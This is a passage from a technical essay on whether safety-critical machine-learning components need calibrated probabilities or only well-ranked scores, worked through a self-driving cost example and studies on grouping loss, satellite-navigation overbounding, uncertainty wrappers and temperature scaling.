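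The words "whatever their costs" are essential because the badly calibrated component passes the test at 1,000 units per error. Relabelling would raise its loss above 77,000 units, yet 46,000 units of that loss are avoidable. Hu and Wu therefore measure the avoidable loss, which they treat as the regret from miscalibration. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest value of this regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it is zero only for perfectly calibrated predictions.

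Their example concerns rain. A forecaster says 40% on half the days, when it actually rains 20% of the time, and 60% on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. Someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more loses nothing from these errors, although the expected calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes one at 30% carries it needlessly on half the days. Hu and Wu prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

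so a small ECE protects every decision maker, though often it exaggerates the harm. For the running example the upper limit is 3.2 units per frame, which is as uninformative as the earlier worst-case bounds.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts can serve users with unknown losses without being fully calibrated. Its standard is that no user should lose more than they would by knowing only the overall frequency, such as "it rains on 30% of days". Calibrated forecasts meet this standard, as do some miscalibrated ones, but a good Brier score alone doesn't guarantee it. The paper defines U-calibration error as the largest excess loss any user could suffer relative to this standard, and shows that forecasters can reduce it faster than ordinary calibration error.

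This is a weak requirement for safety. Hu and Wu point out that a forecaster who says 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always rains has no U-calibration error, because those forecasts are never worse than a constant 50%. In the running example, using the average error rate of 0.00176 for every frame would make the car slow down for every frame in town, for a loss of 100,000. The raw component does better, with a loss of 77,000. At 3,200 units per error, however, its loss is 120,200, and it fails even this test.

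### What safety authors ask for

Authors writing about safety often ask for calibrated scores, but their reasons vary in quality. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, by Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch (2020), lists unreliable confidence among nine concerns about neural networks in cars. If a network reliably signalled when it might be wrong, the car could rely more on its other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and many can assign arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from their training data.

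Not all of these reasons require calibration. A tuned threshold can trigger an emergency manoeuvre or a handover, because each is a yes-or-no decision. Weighing one sensor against another does require numbers on a common scale. High confidence on strange inputs is a problem for both calibrated probabilities and ranked scores, because it spoils the ranking itself. Willers and colleagues also leave open how to establish that a confidence measure is reliable enough for driving, and they note that the usual measures of calibration error depend heavily on the number of bins.

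In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) call it "crucial" that uncertainty estimates be calibrated in safety-critical systems. They define calibration but say little about what goes wrong without it. In the same passage, they recommend judging confidence by how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones. The measures they describe count the errors and correct answers remaining at different thresholds, which requires only a ranking.

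*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) also argues that a robot's safety evaluator must give scores that reflect the robot's true chance of staying safe, because current predictors become dangerously overconfident when something unusual happens. The proposed method lowers the confidence when it finds signs of an anomaly. But a correction that differs from case to case can also change how the cases are ranked, so even if the method made the robot safer, that would not show that the scores had to be probabilities. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) proposes using calibrated estimates during flight to decide whether the landing system is available. It also warns that the estimates will be inaccurate outside normal conditions, when the network could give the aircraft wrong information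 with high confidence.

I find only one of these newer arguments hard for a tuned threshold to meet.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that an object detector assigns confidence to the objects it finds but not to the space between them. To plan its route, a car needs to compare the risk of collision along many possible paths through the same scene. Nobody can tune a threshold for each path in advance, because the paths don't exist until the planner generates them. The paper calls the lack of a calibrated estimate of this risk a major safety gap.

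### Costs that differ from case to case

The motorway, town and car park examples each used one cost ratio, but in real traffic every frame has its own. If a lorry is following closely, slowing down might cost 5 units instead of 1, which raises the cost threshold in town from 0.001 to 0.005. The car should then keep its speed for a frame from band C, where the error rate is 0.002, but should slow down for the same frame if the road behind is empty.

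The best-known experiment on such costs comes from charity fundraising. A letter costs $0.68, and people who respond give different amounts. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) use the rule that a person should get a letter only if their probability of donating exceeds $0.68 divided by the amount they are expected to give. The threshold is 6.8% for an expected gift of $10 and about 1.4% for $50. Ranking people by how likely they are to give isn't enough to decide who should get a letter, because a less likely donor may give more. The same comparison of expected costs and benefits underlies Chow's rule, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states for any table of costs.

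Zadrozny and Elkan used records from a 1998 data-mining contest, with about 95,000 people for training and 96,000 for testing. About 5% had donated. One of their classifiers, naive Bayes, treats all the facts about a person as independent evidence. It ranks people well, but its probabilities are too extreme. To correct them, Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training cases by score, divided them into ten equal bins and replaced each score with the share of donors in its bin.

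| Probabilities used | Profit on the test set |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | $9,531 |
| Everyone certain to donate (write to all) | $10,560 |
| The same 5% for everyone | $12,252 |
| Naive Bayes, corrected by binning | $14,642 |

Binning can't improve the order of the scores, and it loses the order within each bin, so the extra $5,111 comes from better probabilities, not better ranking. Assigning everyone the same 5% probability also earned more than using the uncorrected scores, when each was combined with the expected donation amounts. The uncorrected scores ranked people well but were misleading as probabilities, while the 5% figure was roughly right on average but didn't rank people at all.

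The result is limited evidence against tuning because Zadrozny and Elkan compared ways of estimating probabilities and did not try a cut-off tuned for each size of gift. The rule also needs estimates of gift size, which their companion paper, *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, covers. The charity knows the size of a gift only for people who gave, and they aren't representative of everyone else. A carmaker estimating the harm of a collision in each frame has a similar problem.

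### When the better ranking wins

The better-calibrated model isn't always the better choice when costs vary. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two models on the same data, assuming that the costs become known only when someone uses the model and that every cost ratio is equally likely. Model A, a naive Bayes classifier, has an AUROC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33. Model B, a decision tree, ranks worse, with an AUROC of 0.67, but has a better Brier score of 0.24.

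| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the value implied by the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By rank, so that the share of positive predictions matches the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B has the lower loss under the plug-in rule, which treats the scores as probabilities. If the user instead applies a rank-based rule, which uses only the order of the scores, Model A does better, with a loss of 0.188, the lowest in the table. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a model's expected loss is undefined until someone decides how to set its threshold. They prove that, when costs are evenly spread, the Brier score measures the loss under the plug-in rule and AUROC measures the loss under the rank-based rule.

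So a user can adapt to changing costs without probabilities or new labels. But the rank-based rule depends on costs being spread evenly, and safety costs are far from even. In the running example, a cost threshold of 0.001 would make the rule accept only the safest 0.1% of frames, so the car would slow down for nearly every frame and lose almost 100,000 units. Recalibrating model A is a better way to use its ranking, because its thresholds would then follow from the costs.

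### The speaker recognition evaluations

Speaker recognition has a long record of what happens when a field tunes for one cost setting and the setting then changes. Since 1996 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations in which teams decide whether the same person is speaking in two recordings. Teams used to submit a score and a yes-or-no decision for each comparison. NIST calculated an actual detection cost from the team's decisions and a minimum detection cost from the best threshold for the same scores, chosen after seeing the answers. In the running example, the plug-in rule has an actual cost of 77,000 and a minimum of 31,000.

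Until 2008, NIST's main cost function weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm and assumed that one comparison in a hundred was a true match. Teams could tune their thresholds to this setting every year. In 2010 NIST weighted the two errors equally and assumed one match in a thousand for its main tests. A system should now declare a match only when the recordings were about 1,000 times as probable if they came from the same speaker as if they came from different speakers, up from about 10 times.

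In *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants at first did not know how to calibrate their systems for the new setting. NIST had also underestimated how many comparisons it needed to measure such rare false alarms. The episode shows that thresholds transfer poorly to new settings. It also gives people who favour calibration a reason for caution, because probabilities that are accurate around one in ten can be wrong around one in a thousand, and finding out takes far more data.

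In 2012 NIST stopped asking teams for decisions and required them to submit the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead. The ratio needed to declare a match had just risen from 10 to 1,000. NIST now applied the thresholds itself, once assuming one match in a hundred and once assuming one in a thousand, and averaged the error costs. Teams could no longer benefit from tuning a cut-off in secret, because their scores had to work at thresholds calculated from the error costs and the assumed share of matches. Later evaluations, including the one in 2024, kept the likelihood ratios.

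### One threshold per situation

People who prefer tuned thresholds can answer the motorway example by proposing a separate threshold for each speed. As long as only the costs change, this needs no new labels, because the engineers can reuse the same 100,000 frames to work out the best cut-off for any cost of an accepted error. The car should slow down for band E when that cost is above 10 units, for D as well above 100, for C above 500, for B above 2,500 and for every frame above 10,000.

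In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) have the user of a camera-based object detector state how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. They use 21,831 labelled frames to compute the best threshold for every possible answer, and the resulting list has only 258 entries.

Such a list is equivalent to a calibration curve. The five costs above are 1 divided by the error rates of the five bands, so either can be calculated from the other. For changing costs, then, the two camps have the same information and disagree only about where to keep it. That choice can matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that sells one model to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and costs. If only the company has the labels, the hospitals can't tune anything, but calibrated probabilities let each of them set its own threshold.

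New labels are needed when the frames change as well as the costs. Taylor and colleagues set a budget of 20% for missed objects, but a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds brought the misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The car also has to select the right threshold for the conditions, and when Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera alone, they could not identify fog.

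The separate thresholds had no advantage over a single threshold when judged by the total penalty for misses and false alarms instead of by a budget for misses. Their penalty was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of the single threshold. The two findings are compatible because objects are harder to detect at night, and forcing the miss rate down to its daytime level can add more to the penalty through false alarms than it removes by preventing misses.

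Setting a separate threshold for each driving situation requires many labels. In the running example, band A had 6 errors in 60,000 frames. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate is just under 0.0002, the maximum error rate for keeping speed on the motorway, so a drive of 100,000 frames is barely enough to justify keeping speed even in the safest band. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three types of road make 36 situations, which would need 3.6 million labelled frames at the same standard. If one of these situations makes up a thousandth of all driving, collecting 100,000 frames of it at random means recording 100 million frames. Adding another distinction with two values doubles the number of situations, and any situation that nobody anticipated has no threshold.

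Calibration doesn't remove this need for data. Suppose half the frames in band C come from daytime, with an error rate of 0.0005, and half from dusk, with 0.0035. The average is still 0.002, so a stated probability of 0.002 is calibrated over the whole drive. In town the car would slow down for all 10,000 frames, although accepting the 5,000 daytime frames would save 2,500 units. On a road where an accepted error costs 400 units, the threshold is 0.0025, so the car makes the opposite mistake and keeps its speed at dusk when it should slow down.

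For this reason, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) requires calibration tests within subgroups as well as overall. It gives the example of a model that is underconfident by day and overconfident at dusk and dawn. These tests need labels from each subgroup, as separate thresholds do. Taylor and colleagues found this problem in their own calibrated model, fitted on ordinary road footage. On separate foggy images, 17% of detections with a stated probability near 9.1% were real objects.

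## Two other views: judge by expected cost, or require only safe-side bounds

Both sides so far ask for a property of the score itself, either good ranking or calibrated probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call calibration "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for probabilities to be useful, and would instead choose between systems by the expected cost of the decisions based on their scores. Satellite navigation engineers accept inaccurate risk estimates as long as they never understate the risk.

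### Scoring probabilities by their decisions

Suppose a component states an error probability $q$ for a frame. Someone who believes it picks the action with the lowest expected cost, and the outcome then determines what that action really costs. Ferrer and Ramos use this cost as the score of the stated probability:

$$S(y,q) = C\big(y,\, d(q)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $d(q)$ is the best action if $q$ were true, and $C$ is the cost of that action given that outcome. In the running example, $S$ is 1 unit whenever $q$ is above 0.001. Below that, it is 1,000 units for an error and zero for a correct output. Any score built this way is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no stated probability has a lower expected score than the true one. Summed over the test drive, $S$ is the total cost of the plug-in rule, which is 77,000 units for the raw component.

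This rule tests only one threshold, so stating 0.002 gives the same score as stating 0.9. To judge probabilities for many possible uses, one can average the score over thresholds, with the costs scaled to match each one. Weighting the thresholds equally gives cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability stated for the actual outcome. Weighting each threshold $a$ in proportion to $a(1-a)$ gives the Brier score, so a threshold of 0.001 counts 250 times less than one of 0.5. Ferrer and Ramos therefore prefer cross-entropy for high-stakes uses.

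Every expected score of this kind is the sum of a discrimination part and a calibration part. The discrimination part is the score that remains after recalibrating the probabilities, and it measures how well the component tells risky cases from safe ones. The calibration part is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. For the raw component in town, 31,000 of the 77,000 units are for discrimination and 46,000 are for calibration. When the score is cross-entropy divided by that of a forecaster who always states the overall error rate, the component scores 0.846, of which 0.652 is discrimination and 0.194 is calibration. A score above 1 would mean the component was worse than that constant forecaster.

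Ferrer and Ramos tested this on speech, image and text classifiers. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each number is relative to the best system that ignores the photograph. In the abstention column, the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for declining to answer, so a system that always abstains would score 1.

| System | Errors | Cost with abstention | Cross-entropy |
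|---|---|---|---|
| Resnet-20, recalibrated | 0.083 | 0.311 | 0.101 |
| RepVgg-a2, uncorrected | 0.053 | 0.309 | 0.092 |
| RepVgg-a2, recalibrated | 0.052 | 0.239 | 0.074 |
| Vgg19, uncorrected | 0.068 | 0.486 | 0.153 |
| Vgg19, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.322 | 0.103 |

Miscalibration accounts for about a fifth of the uncorrected RepVgg-a2's cross-entropy, but the model still beats the well-calibrated Resnet-20 in every column, so choosing between them by calibration would have selected the worse system. The abstention column, which is the closest to a fallback decision, is less favourable to their argument. Calibration matters a lot for deciding when to trust the predicted class, though it hardly matters for choosing that class. RepVgg-a2 makes over a third fewer errors than Resnet-20, yet its cost with abstention is almost the same until someone recalibrates it. Vgg19 also makes fewer errors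 than Resnet-20, but its cost with abstention is more than 50% higher.

A speech data set called FVCAUS is a more extreme case. The system's cross-entropy was 1.966, almost twice that of a constant forecaster, and recalibration reduced it to 0.008. The system could separate the two classes almost perfectly, but anyone using its uncorrected probabilities would have done better with a constant forecast. Its expected calibration error was below 0.09, which barely reflects how bad the problem was.

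People who only want a good ranking can accept nearly all of this. They would say that a proper score penalizes a component for bad decisions under the plug-in rule, which a designer who tunes the threshold doesn't make. If labels are available, the fair comparison is between the discrimination parts of the scores. Ferrer and Ramos don't really disagree, since they recommend adding a calibration stage wherever it helps and then rescoring the whole system. Their total score matters most to a buyer who must use the component as is.

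People who want calibration can answer that an average score helps users choose a component but not use the probabilities it outputs. A hospital or a route planner can't learn from a low cross-entropy what to expect from a stated risk of 0.002.

### Different risks behind the same score

Neither tuning nor recalibration can separate frames that have the same score but different true risks, like the daytime and dusk frames in band C. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this problem by the grouping loss, the variance of the true error probabilities $\eta(x)$ among cases with the same stated probability:

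$$\text{GL}(q) = \text{Var}\big[\eta(x) \mid \hat\eta(x) = q\big]$$

Suppose a component assigns a risk of 0.0005 to each of 22,000 frames and gets 11 of them wrong, so the stated risk is exactly right for the group as a whole. Ten of the errors fall in the 2,000 frames where the camera faced a low sun, a rate of 0.005. The other 20,000 frames contain one error. The car keeps its speed for all 22,000 frames because 0.0005 is below the cost threshold of 0.001, and the errors cost 11,000 units. Slowing down only for the low-sun frames would have cost 3,000 units, 2,000 for the fallbacks and 1,000 for the remaining error. The regret is therefore 8,000 units, and no rule that uses only the score can avoid it.

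How much regret does a given grouping loss imply? Some variation is harmless. If half the frames had no risk and half had a risk of exactly 0.001, the average would still be 0.0005, but no frame would call for a different decision. Let $c$ be the observed error rate at this score and $t$ the cost threshold. When $c$ is below $t$, the largest variance that can be harmless is $c(t-c)$, and Theorem 3.4 charges for anything beyond it:

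$$\text{regret per frame} \;\ge\; C_M \max\{0,\; \text{GL} - c(t-c)\}$$

The harmless variance here is 0.00000025 and the actual variance is 0.000002025. The theorem therefore guarantees a regret of at least 0.0018 units per frame, or 39 units in total, but the true regret is 8,000. The paper's upper bound allows about 11,100 units, slightly more than all the errors cost. Like the other regret bounds, these guarantee very little when errors are rare. They still show that the problem is worst when the observed rate equals the cost threshold, because the harmless variance is then zero and any grouping loss causes regret.

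The estimates were more useful in experiments on detecting hate speech, with six pre-trained models, 14 data sets and cost thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Perez-Lebel and colleagues first recalibrated each model, then tried four methods that also use the text, such as retraining the model's last layer. Their estimate of the regret from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in the additional gain from these methods ($r^2 \approx 0.5$). Measures of calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC explained at most a tenth. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one, so work on the calibration curve alone soon stopped helping. The lowest threshold they tried was ten times the one in the running example, and estimating differences within a group of very rare errors would take far more data.

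Either side can describe this problem in its own terms, because the low-sun frames are misranked and also miscalibrated as a subgroup. One of the four methods tested recalibrates separately within regions of the input, which takes fewer resources than retraining but produced a smaller improvement.

### Overbounding in satellite navigation

When an aircraft lands with the help of satellites, its receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the crew can't use the system for that approach. "Almost never" means probabilities of about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$, according to Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?*, and nobody has enough data to know the error distribution that far out.

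In 2000, Bruce DeCleene proposed replacing the unknown distribution with a wider one, usually a normal distribution with an inflated standard deviation. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability that an error is at most $x$, and $F_o(x)$ the same probability under the replacement. The replacement is an overbound if

$$F_o(x) \ge F(x) \text{ where } F(x) \le \tfrac12, \qquad F_o(x) \le F(x) \text{ where } F(x) \ge \tfrac12$$

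The bounding distribution puts at least as much probability on large errors in both directions as the actual error distribution does. The condition covers the whole distribution because several moderate errors can add up to a large one, and a bound on the extreme tails alone would not account for this.

DeCleene showed that if one overbounds each satellite's error, the combined overbounds also bound the combined error. This requires the errors to be independent, and both the true distributions and the overbounds to be symmetric about zero with a single peak.

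Ordinary prediction intervals give looser limits than overbounds when errors are combined. Suppose ten independent errors each have a normal overbound with a standard deviation of one metre, and an engineer wants a limit that their average exceeds only once in a thousand cases. Combining the overbounds gives a limit of about 0.98 metres. With only a separate limit for each error, the engineer has to allow each a tenth of the risk, one in 10,000, and the limit becomes 3.7 metres. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in general form in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* to explain why calibrated intervals aren't enough for a system that adds errors together.

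Real satellite errors often break DeCleene's conditions. For example, signals that bounce off buildings tend to produce lopsided errors. Later researchers therefore developed paired bounds, with one distribution for errors to the left and another for errors to the right, which don't require the errors to be symmetric or single-peaked. Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021), in *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, use a tighter method with two steps for each side. They find a symmetric, single-peaked distribution that bounds the data from that side, then a normal distribution that bounds the first distribution. They applied this method to 12 years of clock and orbit errors from GPS satellites. They assume that the sample represents the true distribution, so their bound doesn't cover the uncertainty from having limited data.

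According to the Inside GNSS article, the conditions for these theorems generally don't hold in the real world, or at least nobody can show that they do. Errors from different satellites are almost never independent, since neighbouring signals pass through the same atmosphere. Engineers still have to judge which data are representative and how much to inflate the result.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to produce overbounds that adapt to conditions such as a satellite's height above the horizon. In one simulation with a lopsided, three-part distribution, the learned bound was 20% wider than the true range that leaves out one case in a thousand on each side. The two-step bound was 29% wider and the paired bound 53%. For the average of ten errors, the learned, two-step and paired bounds were 42%, 72% and 61% wider. A simpler method, which fits a zero-centred normal distribution to a single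 quantile, failed to bound the errors in all three of their simulated distributions, so getting one quantile right isn't enough to ensure a safe distribution. Training enforces the learned bound at 100 evenly spaced quantiles, but a risk of one in a thousand lies beyond the outermost of them.

### Upper limits for learned components

Overbounding applies to errors that have a size, such as metres of position, whereas an output like "path clear" is either right or wrong. The equivalent for a yes-or-no output is a stated error probability at or above the true one. The uncertainty wrapper is designed to provide this. Kläs introduced it using traffic-sign recognition as the example. It estimates a neural network's risk of error while treating the network as a black box.

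*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper works. Engineers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, choose factors that people can understand, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. A decision tree uses these factors to sort cases into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then count each group's errors on separate data that represent the intended use. Instead of the observed error rate, the wrapper reports an upper limit on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. It also estimates the chance that the network is operating outside its intended conditions, for instance from the car's GPS position.

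A decision tree sorts cases into groups with sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a very different risk from one at 14.9 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated pedestrian detection. Random forests, which average many trees, had the most promising Brier scores, but all five methods were slower and harder to interpret than the single tree.

In the running example, the five bands can stand in for the tree's groups. Band B has 10 errors in 25,000 frames, so the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.0007. Band C's limit is about 0.003. The car makes the same decisions with these limits as with the true rates. Even at 99.9% confidence, band B's limit is about 0.00097, just low enough for the car to keep its speed.

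With only 10,000 labelled frames, band B would contain 2,500, and its 95% limit would be 0.0012 even if none of them had an error, so the car would have to slow down for the whole band. In about 12% of such samples, band A would contain at least two errors and its limit would also be above 0.001, so the car would slow down for every frame. More labels reduce the unnecessary slowing caused by this kind of caution, but not the slowing caused by a fixed safety factor.

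The upper limit applies to a group's average, so grouping loss is a problem here too. For the 22,000 frames with 11 errors, the 95% limit is about 0.0008, so the car keeps its speed, but the true risk in the low-sun frames is six times that limit. A wrapper can separate those frames only if its engineers included the sun's position among the factors. If a condition is missing from the data altogether, past errors can't give a valid limit for it. For such cases, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* borrows another method from satellite navigation. The landing system checks whether the runway corners found by the network fit the known shape of the runway, given their stated uncertainties, and rejects the image if they don't.

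*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that the expected calibration error (ECE) can be almost zero while overconfidence is arbitrarily severe, because a few errors at extreme confidence hardly change the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To check whether a component understates its risks, the paper proposes dividing 1 by the stated error probability of each wrong output, adding up the results and dividing by the number of cases. A calibrated component scores about 1, and a higher score indicates overconfidence. The raw component in the running example scores 9.3, about ten standard deviations above 1, despite its tiny ECE.

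This measure has weaknesses as a safety test. Nearly two thirds of the 9.3 comes from band A, where the understated risk doesn't change any decision in town. The measure is also an average, so too much caution in one band can offset too little in another. A component whose risk estimates were twice the true risk in band A, a quarter of it in band C and correct elsewhere would score exactly 1. The car would then keep its speed in band C and lose 10,000 units.

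### The price of caution

Suppose a cautious engineer states every error rate in the running example as five times its true value. Band B now has a stated risk of 0.002, so the car slows down for it, and the total cost rises from 31,000 to 46,000. Accepted errors fall from 16 to 6, but fallbacks rise by 25,000. That is 2,500 more fallbacks for each error prevented, when the costs justify only 1,000.

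The loss from overstating the rates rises in steps. A factor of up to 2.5 causes no loss, because no band crosses the threshold. Above a factor of ten, the car slows down for every frame, so the score is useless. On the motorway, where the cost threshold is 0.0002, a factor of five is enough to make the car slow down for every frame.

Understating every rate fivefold would cost 41,000, less than overstating it fivefold, but the car would accept 36 errors instead of 6. Someone who trusts the cost figures should slightly prefer the understated rates, but there is good reason to prefer the overstated ones if accepted errors must stay below a fixed limit or if 1,000 units seems too low for hitting a pedestrian.

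General-purpose scoring rules can get such comparisons wrong. The table compares four sets of stated probabilities for the same test drive. Each set's cross-entropy and Brier score are divided by those of the constant forecaster.

| Stated probabilities | Total cost in town | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 31,000 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Five times the true rates | 46,000 | 1.08 | 1.89 |
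| Raw component | 77,000 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Overall error rate for every frame | 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cautious probabilities rank last on both general scores, although they lead to the second-lowest cost. Most of the penalty comes from band E, where the stated risk is 50% instead of 10%, but the car slows down there either way. Ferrer and Ramos advise using the application's own costs where they are known, and doing so here changes which component one would choose. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) keeps the Brier score but divides its calibration part into overconfidence and underconfidence. This at least shows that the raw component errs only on the dangerous side and the cautious one only on the safe side.

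Guarantees for each individual output can have even greater drawbacks. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, with a guaranteed chance that the set contains the right label. Seferis, Burton and Cheng tested it with state-of-the-art models on ImageNet and found that it did not deliver the guarantees safety-critical applications require. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee holds only on average across all cases, and that the intervals can become too wide to use when the permitted failure rate is very small.

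People who rely on ranking can reply that a single switch doesn't need cautious probabilities. Multiplying every rate by five leaves the order unchanged, and a cut-off tuned between 0.002 and 0.01 brings the cost back to 31,000. They would build the caution into the certificate for the threshold, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, so that it applies once to all accepted frames rather than separately to each band. Separate limits can also make the ranking worse. A group of 500 frames with no errors has a 95% upper limit of 0.006, twice that of band C with its 20 errors in 10,000, because the group is small.

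People who want calibration object that a car often can't ensure safety by overestimating risk. An upper limit on risk is useful if it only triggers a fallback with known consequences, or if it later goes into a risk budget. But suppose the car has to choose between two paths with true collision risks of 0.002 and 0.005. The engineers have less data on the first path, so its upper limit is 0.01, while the second path's is 0.006. Both limits are above the true risks, but a car that compares them takes the second path, which is more dangerous.

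## Does better calibration bring better ranking?

Separate upper limits for each group can reorder cases as a side effect, as they did for the small group of 500 error-free frames. Ordinary recalibration might also change the order, for better or worse, but the usual corrections leave it almost unchanged, so calibration mostly doesn't improve a classifier's choice of when to abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* notes that people often expect this improvement.

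### What a correction does to the order

In the running example, replacing the five stated error probabilities with the observed rates is a strictly increasing correction. It removes the calibration error but doesn't change the order, so the AUROC and the lowest total cost stay the same.

Other corrections, such as the histogram binning that Zadrozny and Elkan used on the charity's donors, give different scores the same value. Suppose the engineers make their bins too wide, and one bin covers both band B and band C. It contains 30 errors in 35,000 frames, so every frame in it is given an error probability of about 0.00086. That is correct for the bin as a whole, so the calibration is still perfect. But 0.00086 is below the cost threshold of 0.001, so the car now keeps its speed for band C, and no new threshold can separate the two bands.

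| Correction | ECE | AUROC | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | 0.94 | 31,000 |
| Observed rate for each band | 0 | 0.94 | 31,000 |
| Same, with B and C in one bin | 0 | 0.93 | 41,000 |
| Same, with all frames in one bin | 0 | 0.50 | 100,000 |

Isotonic regression merges scores more selectively. It fits the best non-decreasing curve to the labelled outcomes, pooling cases where the observed error rate falls as the stated risk rises. With only 10,000 labelled frames, band B might have one error in 2,500 frames and band C none in 1,000. Isotonic regression would then assign both bands a rate of 1 in 3,500, losing their order because of an unlucky sample. But pooling improves the ranking if the original order really is wrong. When the camera component swaps the scores of bands A and B, pooling them raises the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.93.

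Rabanser and Papernot class both methods as order-preserving and conclude that neither changes the accuracy at each coverage. This holds only if the method merges no scores. Later in the paper, they correctly warn against binning because it makes the choice among tied cases effectively random.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction for neural networks, can actually reverse the order of two cases. It divides the raw class numbers, called logits, by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, and labelled data determine the value of $T$. If the top class leads rival $j$ by $\Delta_j$ logits, its probability becomes

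$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives a higher probability at any temperature. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change how a component that only chooses between "path clear" and "something in the way" ranks its predictions by confidence.

Suppose a network with ten classes classifies two images. In the first image, the top class leads one other class by 4 logits, and the rest are too far behind to matter. In the second, the top class leads each of the nine other classes by 8. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.982 and 0.997, so the second image looks safer. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.881 and 0.858, so the first looks safer. The higher temperature shrinks every lead, and in the second image this moves probability from the top class to nine others instead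 of mainly one. The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 1.8.

Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example of the same effect, but argue that it requires such finely tuned logits that it affects hardly any inputs. I think this is too strong. If the first image is unchanged, any lead between about 6.2 and 8.4 logits in the second would produce a swap between temperatures 1 and 2. Experiments would have to show how often such pairs occur in practice, and the formula doesn't ensure that a swap improves the order.

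Correcting each class's confidence separately can change which class scores highest, and so change the model's answer. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) describes the common approach of fitting one correction per class. With 25,000 labelled ImageNet images and 1,000 classes, each correction has only 25 positive examples to learn from. In the paper's tests, the changed answers often lowered accuracy.

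They propose fitting a single correction to whether the top answer is right, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. With temperature scaling, this penalizes confidence in a wrong answer directly, whereas the standard method lowers it only indirectly, by raising the probability of the true class. Binning still creates ties under this approach, so it still affects the ranking.

### The gap to a perfect order

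Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an oracle that accepts every correct output before any wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the oracle makes no errors until coverage reaches $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, its accuracy on the accepted cases is $a/c$. The selective classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's at the same coverage, and they attribute it to five sources:

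- **Noise.** Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong.
- **Approximation error.** The network is less accurate than the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error.** The score places riskier cases ahead of safer ones.
- **Statistical error.** The test set is finite. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
- **Everything else**, mainly imperfect training and conditions that differ from those in the training data.

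The oracle sets a very high standard. A car that accepts bands A and B covers 85% of the frames with 16 errors, while the oracle would have none at that coverage. If all frames in a band have the same risk, the ranking error is zero, but the gap is still about 0.00019 because the errors can't be distinguished from correct outputs by score.

The paper calls the sum of the five terms an error budget and presents it as an upper bound on the gap, but the bound as printed can fail. Suppose 30% of cases belong to class 1, nothing in the input distinguishes them, and the classifier always predicts class 1. At 30% coverage, the oracle is always right and the classifier is right 30% of the time, so the gap is 0.7. But the paper's formulas give 0.3 for noise and zero for both approximation error and ranking error.

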